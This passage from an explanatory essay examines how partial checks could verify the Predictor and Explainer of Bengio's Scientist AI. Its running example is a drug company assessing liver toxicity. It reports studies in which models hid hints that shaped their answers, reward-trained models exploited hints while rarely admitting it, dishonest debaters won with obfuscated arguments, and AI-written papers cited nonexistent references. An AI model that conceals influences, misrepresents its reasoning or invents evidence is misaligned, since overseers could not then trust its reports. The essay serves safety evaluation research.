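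This would be less useful to the drug company than it sounds, because checking the whole proof is already easy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can do it. The PCP theorem matters more when the checker has far less computing power than whoever wrote the proof. The saving also applies only to the proof. The checker still has to read the claim, which here includes all the proof's premises about the liver.

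More importantly, the method tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true. If the certificate for 1,000 mg of the painkiller were rewritten in the new form, it would pass every random test. Rewriting spreads out errors of reasoning because all of the reasoning is in the text. It can't reveal a fact about the liver that the text omits, which the company can discover only by studying livers.

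Some experiments let one error show up in many places. Instead of testing statements about single enzymes, the company could give volunteers a very small dose of the painkiller and measure how much reactive product their bodies make. The theory predicts 5%, but the second enzyme raises the actual figure to 15%. One measurement would therefore show that the theory was missing something, even though nobody had thought of a second enzyme. It would not detect a poison other than the one being measured.

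### Sampling whole Predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose another kind of sampling to test their theorem's assumptions rather than one system's answers. It concerns R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training.

Researchers would create many networks with random weights and record their losses to see how untrained Predictors are distributed among the bands. They would also run the training many times independently to see which bands it passes through most often. Red-teamers would then look for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands, starting with the most frequent ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

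Suppose the developers claim that R_shell is at most one in a billion. The researchers draw 3,000 Predictors at random from a band and find that three are dangerous. If the claim were true, the chance of finding even one would have been about three in a million, so the claim is almost certainly false.

If all 3,000 are harmless, the rule of three gives a limit of one in 1,000 for that band. If training could raise the dangerous group's share a thousandfold (a C_bad of 1,000), the theorem's bound would be one, which rules nothing out. To support a claim of one in a billion, the researchers would have to inspect about three billion Predictors from each band and find them all harmless. The paper's appendix reduces this requirement a little by bounding each band separately and weighting each bound by how likely training is to be in that band.

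Red-teamers who steer their search towards danger might find a hundred dangerous Predictors in a band where only one in a trillion is dangerous. That would show only that dangerous Predictors exist, which nobody disputes. To refute a claim about what share of the band is dangerous, the red-teamers would need to draw Predictors at random or estimate how many harmless ones their search had skipped.

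Random weights almost never give an accurate network, so Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy, with the loss in place of the energy. They also mention a noisy form of training that keeps moving among networks instead of settling on one. They call such methods useful probes but accept that empirical probes alone cannot certify that R_shell is small. Certifying that would require properly calibrated sampling from the bands, or an argument about why dangerous patterns of error are rare.

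The researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous Predictor. The definition uses the honest posterior, so they would probably have to begin with artificial worlds small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly, like the one with 1,024 theories. The fractions they found there might not hold for a full-sized Predictor.

In such a small world, they could also skip R_shell and C_bad, train 3,000 Predictors from scratch and test every one. If none were dangerous, the chance that the same training would produce a dangerous one would be at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A developer of full-sized systems might be able to afford three training runs. If all three Predictors were harmless, the chance that the next run would produce a dangerous one could still be up to 63%, at the same confidence level.

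## What questions put to the system can establish

A drug company that has bought a single Predictor can't sample others, but it can ask this one as many questions as it likes. If the answers later become known, the company can score the system's probabilities against them. If they don't, it can still check whether the probabilities are consistent with one another.

### Marking probabilities against outcomes

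Suppose the company asks the system how likely each of 1,000 compounds is to damage the liver, and waits for the trial results. To test calibration, the company sorts the answers into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of compounds in that bin that proved toxic. The expected calibration error, one of the measures in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

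The Brier score marks each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 compounds are toxic, and compare three forecasters.

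| Forecaster | Answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% for every compound | 0 | 0.090 |
| Informed | 40% for 200 compounds, of which 80 are toxic; 2.5% for the other 800, of which 20 are toxic | 0 | 0.068 |
| Overconfident | 55% for the same 200; 1% for the same 800 | 0.042 | 0.072 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between compounds. The Brier score reflects this, but it also ranks the overconfident forecaster well ahead of the base-rate one. If the company releases every compound with a stated risk below 2%, it will release 800 compounds based on the overconfident answers, 20 of them toxic, and none based on the informed answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports both calibration and the Brier score because anyone who weighs a probability against consequences needs the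 probability to be right.

Current language models do better than the base rate on some tasks but are not yet reliable forecasters. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions, against 0.076 for a calibrated outside forecast (lower is better). Combining the two lowered the score to about 0.073, so the model added information that the outside forecast lacked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests a task closer to the Scientist AI's intended work, predicting which research ideas will succeed. Training improved small models' Brier scores from about 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.21. But the model with the best Brier score still had a calibration error of about 0.15, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average.

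Testers also have to keep the answers away from the system. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that when models could see the market price for an event, all of them moved their forecasts towards it without reliably beating it, so the test measured copying. The drug company would have the same problem if its questions included its toxicologists' opinions.

### Disasters and questions that never resolve

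Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the system rates 100,000 compounds and gets all but 100 right. It gives each of those 100 a 1% risk of being deadly, but 90 of them are. These mistakes add less than 0.001 to the average calibration error. Some researchers also report the gap between predicted and actual risk in the worst bin, but if 50,000 correctly rated compounds share a bin with these 100, the gap there is only about 0.2 percentage points.

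There may be no usable bin for very small risks. By the rule of three, the company would need about three million harmless cases to support a claim that a risk is below one in a million, and nobody can collect that many for a disaster that could happen only once.

Other questions never get an answer. If the Guardrail blocks a compound, nobody finds out what the compound would have done to patients. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that courts have the same difficulty. If a judge jails a suspect, nobody can check the prediction that he would have reoffended. Bengio and colleagues also class people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so the question of whether a manufacturer meant to deceive might never be resolved.

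### Epistemic caution depends on who is asking

The 2026 paper therefore calls for both calibration and epistemic caution, which means rarely giving near-certain answers where the posterior is less certain. Under this standard, good answers to other questions can't make up for a confident error. But the standard limits only how often such errors occur across users' questions, and that rate can change when users ask about different things.

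Suppose the company asks a million questions a year and the Predictor is overconfident on 0.1% of them. Those 1,000 failures could be exactly the questions asked about one unusual class of molecules. If the company moves into that field the next year and a fifth of its questions concern the class, the failure rate could rise to 20% without any change in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experimenters first test it under new conditions.

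One suggestion is to leave a margin for error. If the Predictor's answers are within half a percentage point of the posterior, an answer of 1.2% means that the posterior is between 0.7% and 1.7%. A company with a limit of 2% could accept that answer but not one of 1.8%, because the posterior could then be as high as 2.3%. The half-point bound holds only for most questions, so the margin gives no protection on the unusual class of questions.

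Testers can't count failures of caution directly, because nobody can calculate the posterior. They can collect the answers to which the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% and see how many prove false. If 12% do, the Predictor may be overconfident, or the data may have favored false answers.

### Checking answers against each other

Consistency tests need no known outcomes. Let A be the statement that the liver turns a compound into a reactive product, and B that the compound damages the liver. Suppose the system gives

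P(A) = 0.7, P(B | A) = 0.9, P(A and B) = 0.5.

By the rules of probability, the third figure, P(A and B), should be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. At least one of the three answers is therefore wrong, but the test does not show which. The third answer may be wrong, but the three would also be consistent if P(A) were about 0.56 or P(B | A) were about 0.71.

A trader who could bet at these odds would make 13 cents whether or not A and B are true. She buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if A and B are both true. She sells a ticket for 90 cents that pays a dollar if both are true and is refunded if A is false. She sells another for 63 cents that pays 90 cents if A is true.

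Fluri and his co-authors showed that such tests can find errors in a system that outperforms every human. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't affect who should win. If the ratings differ, even a beginner can recognise an error without knowing which rating is right. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Swapping the White and Black set-ups in 400,000 positions from real games produced differences that large only 0.01% of the time. Rotating or mirroring a board changed the estimated winning chances by up to 69%.

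Making the program stronger reduced its failures only slowly. With eight times as much search, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also found up to nine times as many serious failures when an algorithm searched for bad positions as when they drew positions at random. Access to the inside of a model helped in a similar way. In a test on human-rights cases, rewording a random fact seldom changed a model's verdict, but rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation.

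The same researchers asked two language models 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
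| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. Reducing one kind of inconsistency did not make GPT-4 more consistent in general. When the researchers told it to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose to 17.3%.

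### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader like the one above could guarantee. They tested language models from several companies against ten rules, and most of the models answered 500 sets of related questions for each rule. A model failed on a set if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the rule in the worked example on 41% of the sets based on forecasting sites and 66% of those based on news articles.

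Forecasters that did well on this rule also tended to be accurate. The correlation between violations of the rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing that test is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers tested only a few forecasters, and part of the link exists because stronger models do better at both.

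A forecaster's answers can be consistent but uninformative. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the tests on opposites and paraphrases, although it breaks the rule in the worked example because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities to satisfy one rule, the model did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other rules.

Later experiments had more success by changing how a model reaches its answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that reconciling related forecasts by examining the reasoning behind each one improved both consistency and accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced inconsistency, though nobody had trained for that.

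Newer models mostly follow the simplest rules of probability. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while two other models did so 5% and 10% of the time. But all five put probabilities in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of tests where the probability should have consistently risen or fallen as a "dose" increased. Gemini's rate was 33% in English and 47% in Japanese.

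*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly found that most models did very well on two simple checks of the possible outcomes of an event. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, however, notes that forecasting systems usually get each question separately and then often break even elementary rules. For example, a system might give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. Testers should therefore ask related questions separately, so that the system can't make the numbers match.

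A Scientist AI would also face a consistency test of its own, because its Predictor can reach an answer by two routes. It can answer directly, or average over unobserved statements that the Explainer proposes. Suppose the Predictor gives a compound a 15% chance of damaging the liver when asked directly. It also gives a 30% chance that a second enzyme acts on the compound, with a 60% risk of damage if so and 5% if not. The second route gives

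0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%,

so the two answers conflict. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this test to ordinary language models, which have had no training to make the routes agree. The Scientist AI's training would penalise such conflicts, so passing would be weaker evidence of accuracy for it than for a model that had become consistent without being trained to. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better.

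### Tests of what the words mean

Bengio and colleagues propose further tests for any working version of their design, to check that the Predictor reads statements as people intend. Applied to the drug company's system, they might look like this:

- Paraphrase and translation: "Compound C damages the liver", "Compound C is toxic to the liver" and the same sentence in French should all get the same probability.
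- Entailment: "Compound C destroys liver cells" can't be more likely than "Compound C harms liver cells".
- Contradiction: "The body clears compound C within an hour" and "Compound C stays in the blood for a week" can't both be likely.
- Minimal pairs: "Compound C is safe for the liver" and "The manufacturer said that compound C is safe for the liver" differ only in whether somebody said it, and the Predictor must treat them differently.

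If the company has the manufacturer's brochure, the Predictor should give the second statement in the minimal pair a probability of nearly 100%, and the first perhaps 60%. If it raises the first to 100% whenever a brochure makes the claim, it is treating claims as facts. Today's models have a similar weakness. LawZero cites a medical study in which researchers added one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, to descriptions of patients. Leading models accepted the detail and built on it about two-thirds of the time.

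Bengio and colleagues also want tests in fields where the training data consist mostly of claims. The Predictor would have had little practice with statements of plain fact in those fields. An example would be the side effects that patients describe online.

A difference between the two answers in a minimal pair is not enough to show that the Predictor is reporting its own estimate, because it might answer the first question with what a sensible toxicologist would say after reading the brochure sceptically.

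### Knowledge that no examiner can mark

In 2021 Paul Christiano and two co-authors described a general form of this difficulty, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose that a network, in learning to predict trial results, comes to represent a second liver enzyme that no scientist has discovered. When asked about the enzyme, the network could report what it represents or predict what an expert would say. The two methods give the same answer to every question that experts get right. But if asked how likely it is that the second enzyme exists, the network might answer 90% by the first method and 1% by the second, and experts would mark the 1% as correct.

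More questions of the same kind would not help, because the examiners share the mistake. Consistency tests would not help either, because the imagined expert's beliefs could all be consistent. Trial results are better evidence because they don't depend on what anyone believes. A system that only imitated experts would fail to predict which patients the second enzyme would harm. But a system could use what it knows to predict the trial results and still give the expert's answer when asked about the cause.

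Bengio and colleagues reply that their design makes such knowledge easier to reach. Many models represent unobserved causes as unlabelled numbers, but the Scientist AI represents them as sentences in the same language as the data, so an inspector can ask about a second enzyme even if no record mentions one. The Predictor also has to use these sentences during training, because the probabilities it gives them feed into its final predictions. If it gave the existence of a second enzyme a probability of only 1%, the predictions it reached through that statement would understate the harm seen in the trials, and the training loss would be higher.

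In his 2025 talk, Bengio also argued for his promise that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. He assumed the system answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and argued that with enough data and computing power the worst it can do is answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. Most questions about harm have uncertain answers, so he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, which is definitely true or false given the data. If the system can't answer confidently that the risk is below the limit, people should not go ahead. The company might then lose a good drug because the system withheld knowledge, but it would not release a bad one on a false assurance.

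This would be enough for many safety decisions if it held for the company's actual system. But the claim is about the limit of training, and examiners can't confirm that a particular Predictor has come close enough to that limit on questions they can't mark. The 2026 paper accepts that eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved".

Bengio also said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of the unobserved statements might drift during training. He suggested checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model gives the same words. This would catch some strange readings, but ordinary models learn from human writing, so a system that simply answered as people do would probably pass.

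Developers could partly test a Predictor on past discoveries. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until the early 1980s, when researchers found that a bacterium causes many of them. Developers could train a Predictor only on records from before that discovery and ask it what causes ulcers. If it gave the bacterium a 30% chance when almost no doctor of the time would have, it would be doing more than repeating expert opinion. A low probability would be harder to interpret, because the old records may contain too little evidence. The test works only for discoveries that people have since made.

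### Honest answers and correct models

For the honesty-based case, consistency tests have an advantage over other checks because a tester can run them without calculating the posterior. The posterior obeys the rules of probability exactly, so if a Predictor's answers break those rules, at least one answer must differ from the posterior. But the tester can't tell from one failure whether the cause is a hidden goal or ordinary error.

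A system's answers can also be consistent but false. Bengio and colleagues expect that consistency across paraphrases, entailments and contradictions would be hard to maintain for a Predictor that steers people towards harm. This is plausible for a single false answer, which has to fit thousands of related ones. But the Predictor could derive all its other answers from the false claim that the second enzyme does not exist, and they would then be consistent. The company would need an experiment, such as the small-dose study in volunteers, to expose the error.

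Queries support the model-based case less, because they test a theory's predictions without establishing its structure. Suppose that in one theory of the painkiller, a single enzyme converts 15% of the dose into the reactive product, while in another, that enzyme converts 5% and a second enzyme converts 10%. The company could ask 10,000 questions about healthy volunteers who take nothing else and get the same answers from both theories. But if a patient's other medicine blocks the shared enzyme, the first theory predicts no reactive product and the second predicts 100 mg from a 1,000 mg dose. An inspector could distinguish the theories with one question about that patient, but she would have to think of asking it.

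Consistency tests hardly help here either, since a theory that lacks the second enzyme can still be consistent. A certificate also has to hold for every patient at every permitted dose, but each answer covers only the case asked about.

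## What summaries and explanations can establish

A toxicologist who wants to know why the system rates a painkiller as safe is more likely to ask for its reasons than to ask it thousands of questions. Suppose she receives a two-page summary in which one liver enzyme turns the drug into a reactive product that the liver easily neutralises. Even if every sentence matches a statement in the theory, the summary could omit a dangerous interaction with a common antibiotic. To rule that out, she would have to compare the summary with all ten million statements in the theory.

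A summary is a new claim about the theory, and it can be wrong even if the theory is right. A reader can't confirm a summary just by reading it, however clear it is, so she needs a separate reason to believe that it matches the theory. In the 2026 design there may be no written theory, so the question is whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer.

### How the Explainer contributes to an answer

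When the Predictor averages over unobserved statements instead of answering directly, the Explainer samples a small set of statements that may be relevant to the question. The Explainer can also arrange them to show which depend on which, but only the Predictor assigns the probabilities that they are true.

Suppose the question is whether a compound damages the liver. The Explainer proposes that an enzyme turns the compound into a reactive product, and that this product binds to liver proteins. The Predictor gives the first statement a probability of 70%, and the second 80% if the first is true. It puts the risk of damage at 50% if both are true and at 3% otherwise. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so the answer is

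0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.03 ≈ 29%.

The system can return the statements with its answer, much as a mathematician might attach a proof sketch. It can also repeat the process with other sets of statements and average the results. An exact answer would require considering every relevant statement at once, so Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth".

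### What the training penalty catches

If the system gave the same explanation but answered 2%, training would penalise the conflict with the 29% that the stated figures imply. Bengio and colleagues conclude that training penalises a rationale that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion. This links the explanation to the answer more closely than ordinary prose does.

But the calculation balances whether or not the statement is relevant. Suppose the Explainer proposed only that the compound's catalogue number is even, and the Predictor put the risk of damage at 29% either way. The average would be 29%, with no conflict to penalise, and the toxicologist would learn nothing. The penalty for contradictions can therefore miss omissions. The Explainer is supposed to learn which statements are most relevant, but the paper gives no limit on how often it will leave out an important one.

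Like consistent answers, a consistent explanation can start from a false figure. If the Predictor gave the first statement 2% instead of 70%, the answer would fall to about 4%. But a toxicologist who knew the chemistry might question the 2%, and she would have less information to judge by if she saw only the answer of 4%.

Some of the reasoning is never put into words. In the example, the 50% risk comes straight from the network. The Explainer could break it down into further statements, but those would need probabilities too, and at some point the network has to supply a number without a reason. The network may also contain knowledge that never appears in its statements, which is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest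 agent. LawZero claims only that a dangerous Predictor is improbable, so the proof doesn't contradict it.

Averaging over stated reasons doesn't always improve an answer. *Latent Coherence* compared direct answers with averaged ones for seven recent language models, on 95 problems with known solutions. In one type of problem, the model had to work out from a source's record whether the source was careful. The two answers differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the other models. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so a gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. Where the gaps were large, the averaged answers were usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash but had the larger errors for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

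### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, and researchers have tested whether that working can be trusted. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the working mentions the hint.

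In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their written working mentioned the hints they had used, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When the researchers trained models with rewards for results, the models learned to exploit hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

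Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. Depending on the model, between 39.7% and 89.9% of the influenced answers came with an acknowledgement of the hint. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though the shortness of the answers may partly explain the gap. Either way, a company that read only the final explanation would usually not learn about the hint.

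These rates depend partly on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies are weak evidence of a real difference.

The written working may also add less than it seems to. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that probes, which are small programs that read a network's internal activity, could predict before a model had written a word whether it would use a hint. They predicted this as accurately as another language model that read all of the working.

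Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation leaves things out. In some models, other tests rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. Allowing more computation raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps even if those steps never named it. This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help the toxicologist much, because she needs to know if a manufacturer's brochure influenced the answer, whether leaving it out makes the explanation unfaithful or only incomplete.

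Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. One model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured

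gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, so a model's explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge.

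But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

### How far these results apply to the Scientist AI

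Nobody has run such tests on a full Scientist AI, because none exists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

A reasoning model can write out steps that have no effect on its answer. A Scientist AI should do better when it answers through the Explainer, because the system computes the answer from the probabilities of the stated reasons. Young cites earlier research in which splitting a question into subquestions made a model's reasoning more faithful, and the Explainer does something similar. LawZero also rules out rewarding the system for the effects of its answers, whereas the figure of less than 2% came from models trained on rewards.

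An explanation could still omit something that influenced the Predictor's probabilities. For example, a brochure might lower its estimate for the reactive product from 70% to 40%, while the explanation mentions the enzyme but not the brochure. Sorting claims from facts should make this less likely, but that remains to be tested. The experiments on language models show a failure that developers should look for, but not how often it would occur in the new design. Developers could run the same tests on the first working version, since they require only questions, answers and explanations.

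### Arguments that nobody can fault

Even a complete and accurate explanation can mislead if it is too long to check. Researchers have studied this problem in AI debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. The systems break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can settle.

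Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could win. Suppose one system argues in 1,000 steps that a compound is safe, and one of the steps is false. The system doesn't need to know which one. Its opponent knows from separate evidence that the compound is toxic, but it can't find the false step because every step looks 99.9% likely to be true. If it challenges a step at random, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of choosing the false one. The judge sees a convincing argument that the opponent can't fault, which is also what he would see if the argument were correct.

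Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that they arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them. A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. That would be little use for a theory of ten million statements, because partial inspection is meant to avoid reading everything.

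In the newer protocol, a prover called Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator called Bob gives each a probability. Alice then chooses one of Bob's figures and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. So Alice has to find the error in Bob's figures, whereas the older protocol made Bob find the flaw in her argument. Suppose Bob gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.8%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are true is

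0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%.

To save her argument, Alice has to show that a particular figure is clearly wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using a comparable amount of computation.

An honest Alice can lose in the same way. Even if all 1,000 steps are true, Bob can defeat the argument by lowering the probability of each by a fifth of a percentage point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts don't have a large effect on the conclusion. For example, Alice might cite three independent studies, any one of which would be enough. Even if Bob gave each study only a 90% chance of being sound, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one was. The protocol errs on the side of caution by rejecting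 her claim, even if it is true, when she can find only fragile arguments for it.

Three of the paper's authors fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability. The corrected theorem still describes how ideal players would behave, and actual training may not produce such players. It also takes human judgement as the final authority on the smallest claims, so if people are wrong about how the liver works, a debate can end in the wrong answer even though both sides followed the rules.

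The Scientist AI divides the work similarly: the Explainer proposes statements and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. If an explanation depends on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct is about 37%, though a prose summary might sound almost certain. Calculating this helps only if the Predictor's probabilities are right. Nobody trains the Explainer to challenge them as Alice challenges Bob's, so the theorem about debate doesn't apply.

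### Summaries that come with a proof

For some theories, a computer can prove that a summary leaves out nothing dangerous. The summary has to be a sound abstraction, a smaller model that allows everything the larger model allows and possibly more.

Suppose people take a painkiller every day, and liver damage begins when more than 100 mg of a reactive product builds up. The theory describes 5,000 kinds of patient, who differ in age, diet, genes and other medicines. For each kind, it gives the share of the product that remains in the liver from one day to the next and the amount that a new dose adds. The summary is a single line:

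tomorrow's amount ≤ half of today's amount + 20 mg.

A program confirms that all 5,000 entries obey this rule. The toxicologist can work out the rest herself. A patient who has at most 40 mg today can have at most 20 + 20 = 40 mg tomorrow. The patient starts with none, so the amount never exceeds 40 mg. This holds for every kind of patient in the theory, for any number of days, although the toxicologist has read none of the entries. It also doesn't matter who wrote the summary, since the program would have rejected a false one.

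A prose summary might state that the product clears quickly and doesn't build up. This could be true of 4,999 kinds of patient and false of one whose liver keeps 90% of the product each day. With 20 mg added daily, the amount in that patient would exceed 100 mg on the seventh day. A reader would have no reason to suspect this, but the program would stop at the entry that broke the rule.

The guarantee carries over from the summary to the theory because every course of events in the theory's model has a counterpart in the summary's smaller model. If nothing in the summary's model leads to damage, nothing in the theory's model does. The reverse doesn't hold, because the summary may allow outcomes that the theory excludes. A loose summary could therefore lead the toxicologist to reject a drug that is safe according to the theory, and she can't use such a summary to show that the drug relieves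 pain.

The proof, like the certificate for the 1,000 mg dose, doesn't establish anything about real livers. If a second enzyme, missing from the theory, added another 40 mg a day, a patient who keeps half of the product would have 60 mg after the first dose, 90 mg after the second and 105 mg after the third.

The company can test the one-line rule on people much more easily than it can test the theory. The rule allows only 20 mg after one dose, so volunteers who had 60 mg would break it at once. If the rule holds in every patient, the 40 mg limit holds too, even if much of the theory is wrong. But a small trial could miss rare patients who break the rule.

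All this suits the model-based case, but the 2026 design has no written theory for a program to check. Bengio and colleagues expect to eventually need mathematics that handles abstraction better, but they leave it out of their paper.

### Claims that link to evidence

Few parts of biology will reduce to a one-line statement with a proof. A less demanding approach is to link each claim in a summary to something a reader can check.

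Google researchers have tried this with research papers written by AI. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a principle called chain of evidence, which requires every claim to have a recorded link to evidence that supports it. A reported score might link to the experiment's log, and a description of a method might link to the code that ran. Their AI system attaches these links as it writes, and a separate component compares each claim with its source. If a claim goes further than the evidence, the system restates it more cautiously.

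They also built an audit for any system's papers. It reruns the code to see whether it reproduces the reported score, and checks whether the code solves the task or cheats, for example by reading the answers from a file. It also looks up every reference in scholarly databases and uses language models to assess whether the methods section matches the code.

The researchers applied the audit to 75 papers on five computing problems. In papers from the worst rival system, 21% of the references were to papers that don't exist. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code contained a simple rule of thumb. Google's system had no invented references, and all its scores passed the check. Since Google designed both the system and the audit, an outside test would be more convincing. But the invented references and mismatched code are still useful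 evidence, because a reader who had only the papers could easily have believed the references and descriptions.

These were favourable conditions for an audit, because anyone with the code can run it again in an afternoon. A claim about liver damage, by contrast, may link to a trial that took three years. The database check also doesn't test whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it.

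Links to the evidence would make a summary much easier for the drug company to test. If the summary of a compound's risks contained 40 claims, toxicologists could follow every link in a few days. They would probably find the unsupported claims, but they could still miss what the summary left out. Under Google's principle, a summary is complete if every claim in it has evidence, so a summary that ignored an unfavourable study could count as complete. To look for such gaps, the company would have to start from the evidence, for example by drawing unfavourable results at random from its own records and checking how many the summary takes into account.

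## How a partial check and a design argument strengthen each other

Even if the drug company runs all these checks and finds nothing wrong, it has examined only a small part of the theory, so it needs a reason to think the rest is as good. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power stations have the same problem with software, because they can test a program in only a few of the situations in which it will run. Some of them have worked out how much they can conclude from tests that find no faults, and how much more they can conclude when they also have a good argument for the design.

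### A million years of testing

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that people's lives depend on. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system fails once every

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours,

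or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one fault and below 0.1% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target. Each successive fault causes failures less often, so finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

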